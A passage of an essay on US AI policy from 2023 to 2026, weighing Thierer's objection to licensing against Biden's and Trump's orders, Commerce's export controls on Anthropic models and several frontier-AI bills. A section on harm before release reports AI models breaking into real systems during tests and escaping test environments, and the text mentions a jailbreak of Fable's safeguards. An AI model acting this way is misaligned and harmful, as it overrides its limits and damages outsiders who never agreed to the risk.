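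The order ended before any court ruled on whether its reporting duty was lawful. A ruling would not have settled the dispute over permission, because a reporting duty can be unlawful without being a licence. Thierer's objection to licensing could also apply to a scheme that Congress lawfully passed.

### Guidance, the FTC and government contracts

Thierer's prediction about voluntary guidance has better support in the order's provisions on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Section 4.3 required the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's voluntary framework into safety guidelines for the owners of such systems. Within 240 days of finishing the guidelines, officials were to take steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". For these industries, Biden had openly ordered the conversion of voluntary guidance into mandates that Thierer feared would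 happen indirectly. The resulting standards would have been compulsory, but they would not necessarily have required anyone to ask permission.

In other industries the effect would have been less direct. Chilson explains how guidance gains legal force. If a company claims to follow a standard and doesn't, the FTC can sue it for deception. The commission can also cite accepted best practice as evidence that a company acted unfairly, as it has after data breaches. In a negligence case, a court can treat a testing standard as the level of care a developer owed. These are the kind of after-the-fact remedies that Thierer prefers to permission. His objection applies more strongly to new FTC rules made in advance. Biden encouraged the commission to consider such rules but did not order it to, because it is nominally independent.

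Federal contracts were another source of leverage. The Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government's private sector regulation* (2023), which quoted Thierer's line about permission slips, noted that federal buying power could give the agencies' technical standards a large effect on AI development. But a company that rejects the government's terms loses one customer and can still sell to everyone else. The terms would work something like a licence only for a firm that depends on federal contracts.

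The order's health care provisions came closest to pre-market approval. Biden told the health secretary to develop ways of "enabling pre-market assessment" of AI tools in medicine. The FDA already reviewed many medical devices, including some software, before sale, so this built on an existing permission system without extending it to AI in general.

### Less than fifteen months in force

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent version. Any company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have to notify the bureau each quarter, then answer its questions within 30 days. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), put the penalty for failing to report at up to $10,000 or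 a year in prison.

The proposal had no stage at which BIS could approve or refuse anything. A company that gave notice on 15 April of a training run planned for June could start in June even if the bureau objected. If it finished quickly and released the model in September, before the next notice was due on 15 October, officials might not see the red-team results until after the release. Someone who wanted the government to review models before release would have found this rule too weak.

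The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned that the order as a whole would raise barriers for newcomers, and Chilson told the subcommittee that companies might keep their models small to avoid reporting. The bureau's estimates make both effects look unlikely for this rule. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, and to require 5,000 hours of work a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. At the 2023 chip prices that Kapoor and Narayanan used for Falcon, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost more than $100 million. No company would give up such a model to avoid two months of paperwork, though it might worry more about handing over its secrets. The bureau also expected the number of covered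 companies to grow.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (US Code note, reproduced by CustomsMobile). A second Trump order that month told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Thierer had pointed out in a footnote to his testimony that a different president could change an executive order "with the stroke of a pen".

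Agencies had therefore not created the layers of permission slips by the time the order ended, and Commerce's main proposal was not moving toward them. But this is weak evidence against Thierer's longer-term warning. If Homeland Security finished its infrastructure guidelines on schedule, the deadline for steps to make them mandatory was in late December 2024, four weeks before the order was revoked. Environmental impact statements, his model for how paperwork grows into delay, took decades to reach their present length. The steady release of new models in 2024 also does not show that reporting was harmless, because the bureau said the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use".

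In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced a real permission requirement under export law, not under Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the department added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the rule, the department announced that it was withdrawing it. The control covered sending weights abroad and did not require approval for a release within the United States. Repealing Biden's order had not affected the government's export-control powers. Trump signed an AI order of his own in June 2026.

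## 2025 and 2026: federal review of models before release

With Biden's order gone, Thierer turned to state regulation. In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 18 September 2025, Thierer (2025) said more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including over 130 in New York. He asked for a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state rules on frontier models and state requirements for audits and impact assessments. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws. Much of the testimony concerns the cost of complying with many inconsistent rules, a separate objection from his complaint about having to ask permission.

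Thierer proposed that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and said that Congress could give both bodies more authority and money. One of his reasons was that federal officials can see classified intelligence that state officials can't. That is a good argument for federal rather than state control, but it doesn't settle how much power federal officials should have.

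A single national rule can also require developers to get a licence. Eleven days after the hearing, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Reason (2025), the bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment.

### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

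The Trump administration began to consider its own review after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which developers would release such models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Taken literally, this would be a permission rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

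Others in the administration resisted. Tech Policy Press reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down Hassett's comments internally. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, even after officials had rewritten the draft to forbid compulsory licensing. Thierer had predicted the same of Biden's voluntary guidance. Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

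Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review in three stages:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which systems count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
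- The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before its public release.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order cites no specific statute as its authority. An essay in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required preclearance without a statute authorising it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

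The disclaimer covers only section 3, however, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Under section 5, the order also creates no right anyone can enforce in court, so a developer pressured to take part could not sue based on the word "voluntary".

Trump's order, unlike Biden's, asked developers for access to models before release, but it made participation voluntary, whereas Biden had made reporting compulsory. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers might therefore decline. An advocate of regulation, also in Just Security, called the lack of mandatory review the order's main flaw. The advocate also argued that hacking ability is a more testable standard than whether a model could help build a biological weapon. If so,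 a review confined to hacking would partly avoid Thierer and Chilson's objection that audits depend on contested values.

Kristian Stout, a critic of regulation at the International Center for Law & Economics, welcomed the rejection of licensing but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could still produce a "de facto gatekeeping regime".

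### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the US government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. To make sure it complied, the company disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. It said that the software flaws found with the jailbreak were minor and that other public models could find them without one.

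Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. The letter was an "is informed" notice, in which Commerce tells a company in confidence that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The licence requirement is a permission rule, even though Commerce imposed it on one company whose product was already on the market.

The legal basis was doubtful. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals in general. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet is an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but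 only if someone "releases" the technology itself. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a process called distillation. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form, yet the regulations don't treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce might have had a clearer route if it had not withdrawn Biden's export rule on model weights in 2025. Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June. A week later, in a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day.

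OpenAI had meanwhile changed its release plans, though no published legal order required it to. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Sam Altman wrote that the company had intended an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing. His article for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, says that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. The framework was still secret in October. In a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asked which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The Foundation for American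 Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of OpenAI's preview, had already called the order a de facto preapproval regime.

Commerce's action against Anthropic is evidence of what the government can do to a firm that goes ahead without approval. The department had just taken a rival's leading product off the market, and OpenAI knew this when the government asked it to wait. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to agree, such as good relations with a large customer or concern about hackers. Conner's claim is therefore well supported for the most capable models in the summer of 2026. Whether it describes a lasting system is harder to judge, because the framework is unpublished and outsiders can't check its terms.

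### Thierer's response to a Republican administration

Thierer criticised the Anthropic order within days. In remarks to Politico, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said "we don't want to have a situation where politically unfavored actors" suddenly have to pull models from the global market. He said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic", and that the proposal to vet advanced models was "not voluntary at all".

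Thierer and Chilson also wrote a joint post, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). They disagreed with Anthropic's approach to regulation but called the government's action "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". They predicted that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models" and objected to a "Sword of Damocles" over every laboratory.

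Thierer took the same position under both presidents. He had objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, and in 2026 he and Chilson accused Trump's Commerce Department of using export law arbitrarily. He had better evidence the second time, because in June 2026 he could point to two models that customers had lost overnight. Biden's reporting requirement had never stopped a release, so Thierer had to base his earlier objection on what agencies might do later.

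Thierer's own framework complicates this objection, however, because he has long accepted that agencies may recall dangerous products, and Anthropic itself described the order as a recall. He and Chilson objected that the government gave no reasons and no indication of when it might act again. Congress could correct these procedural faults and still let officials withdraw a model. Anthropic's statement supports a similar arrangement, in which the government could block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

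It is less certain whether politics drove the order. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models. But the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back too, and Commerce dropped the controls after 18 days. Conner, a harsh critic of the administration, acknowledges that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate". The risk he describes doesn't depend on the motive in this case, because officials applying secret rules could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model and refuse the other's. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) similarly warned that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favour.

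### Harm before release

Supporters of regulation gained new evidence in the same months. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

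Other companies had similar failures. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their testing environment, according to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

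These incidents are a problem for a system that approves models at the point of sale. Suppose a developer tests a model in April, applies for approval in June and plans to release it in August. If the model breaks into a hospital's network during the April tests, a review that starts in June is too late to prevent it. Compulsory review could even add to the danger, because the examiners would want to run their own hacking tests.

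These cases are also hard to handle with after-the-fact remedies. The owner of the hacked system is not the developer's customer and never agreed to any risk. The owner may not notice the intrusion, or may be unable to trace it to a model the public has never heard of. Anthropic disclosed what had happened in the four cases it examined, which made it easier to claim compensation. The prospect of paying compensation would still encourage a company to isolate its tests properly.

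Thierer usually argues that existing law can address AI harms. In August he joined a podcast discussion of whether existing laws and liability could do so without giving governments broad authority over releases. The R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026) describes the episode as a discussion of who should decide when a model is safe enough for the market. The incidents also raise the question of what a developer owes to outsiders while the model is still in the laboratory.

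The break-ins do not meet all five of Thierer's conditions for precaution, because none was catastrophic. They were tangible and immediate, though, and their recurrence at several companies makes further ones hard to dismiss as speculation. His 2025 testimony still leaves room for a federal response, since it would have NIST and CAISI oversee the security of frontier models. Those bodies could set standards for isolating tests and require prompt reports of failures without making developers wait for approval.

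### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further. On 3 September, Sanders' office announced their bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had safety rules in place. They introduced it later that month.

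Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, and it might already apply to some models on sale in 2026 because it is so broad.

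Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill on 28 September in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They objected to prison terms of up to 20 years, a pause with no fixed end and a new cabinet department to control the technology. They also accused Sanders of contradicting himself, because he had earlier proposed funding public programmes from AI companies' profits, which a pause would reduce. They suggested his true aim might be government control.

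The charge of contradiction is weak, because a legislator can consistently want to ban the most dangerous systems and tax the profits from the rest, even if the ban lowers the revenue. The complaint about the open-ended pause is stronger. The pause would last until the regulator had working review processes, so a slow or underfunded agency could prolong it. "Mother, may I?" is too mild a label for this bill. Its ban on superintelligence counts as prohibition on Thierer's scale of responses to risk, since no developer could get permission.

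### The proposals after the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 4 November, in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted that they would concentrate on investigations and were unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law. He expected states to add more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and local governments to attach more conditions to data centre permits. Those permits are a form of permission-based regulation, but they apply to buildings, not models.

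By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so even if one passed, Thierer would not get the preemption he asked for in 2025.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

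Several of these proposals rely on a government power to block a model's release. If officials do nothing, the developer can go ahead, whereas under a permission rule it would have to keep waiting.

| Proposal | Main demands | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Permission |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Blocking power |
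| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Blocking power, inspection and liability |
| Amodei's plan | Assessments, outside testing and a fixed wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor | Blocking power over training, plus a timed delay |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence; a pause until a regulator can review models | Prohibition, probably followed by permission |

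Thierer's critique applies directly to the MONITOR Act. It applies less directly to a blocking power, under which the government has to justify stopping a product. But the summer of 2026 showed that this difference can disappear. If officials can block a model for reasons they don't publish, a prudent company will ask permission before releasing it. A blocking power stays distinct from a licence only if the law limits the grounds for using it and lets a developer challenge the decision quickly. Conner wants any such power to come with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override, which would address much of Thierer and Chilson's complaint about the Anthropic order.

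The proposals also differ in whether they would address harm during testing. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies at release, too late to prevent an intrusion like those Anthropic described. Evaluators inside a laboratory, which both Amodei and the SAFE AI Act propose, could check that a test network has no connection to the internet before anyone starts the model. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, whether or not they had released the models. This provision is the closest of any here to Thierer's preference for restitution over permission.
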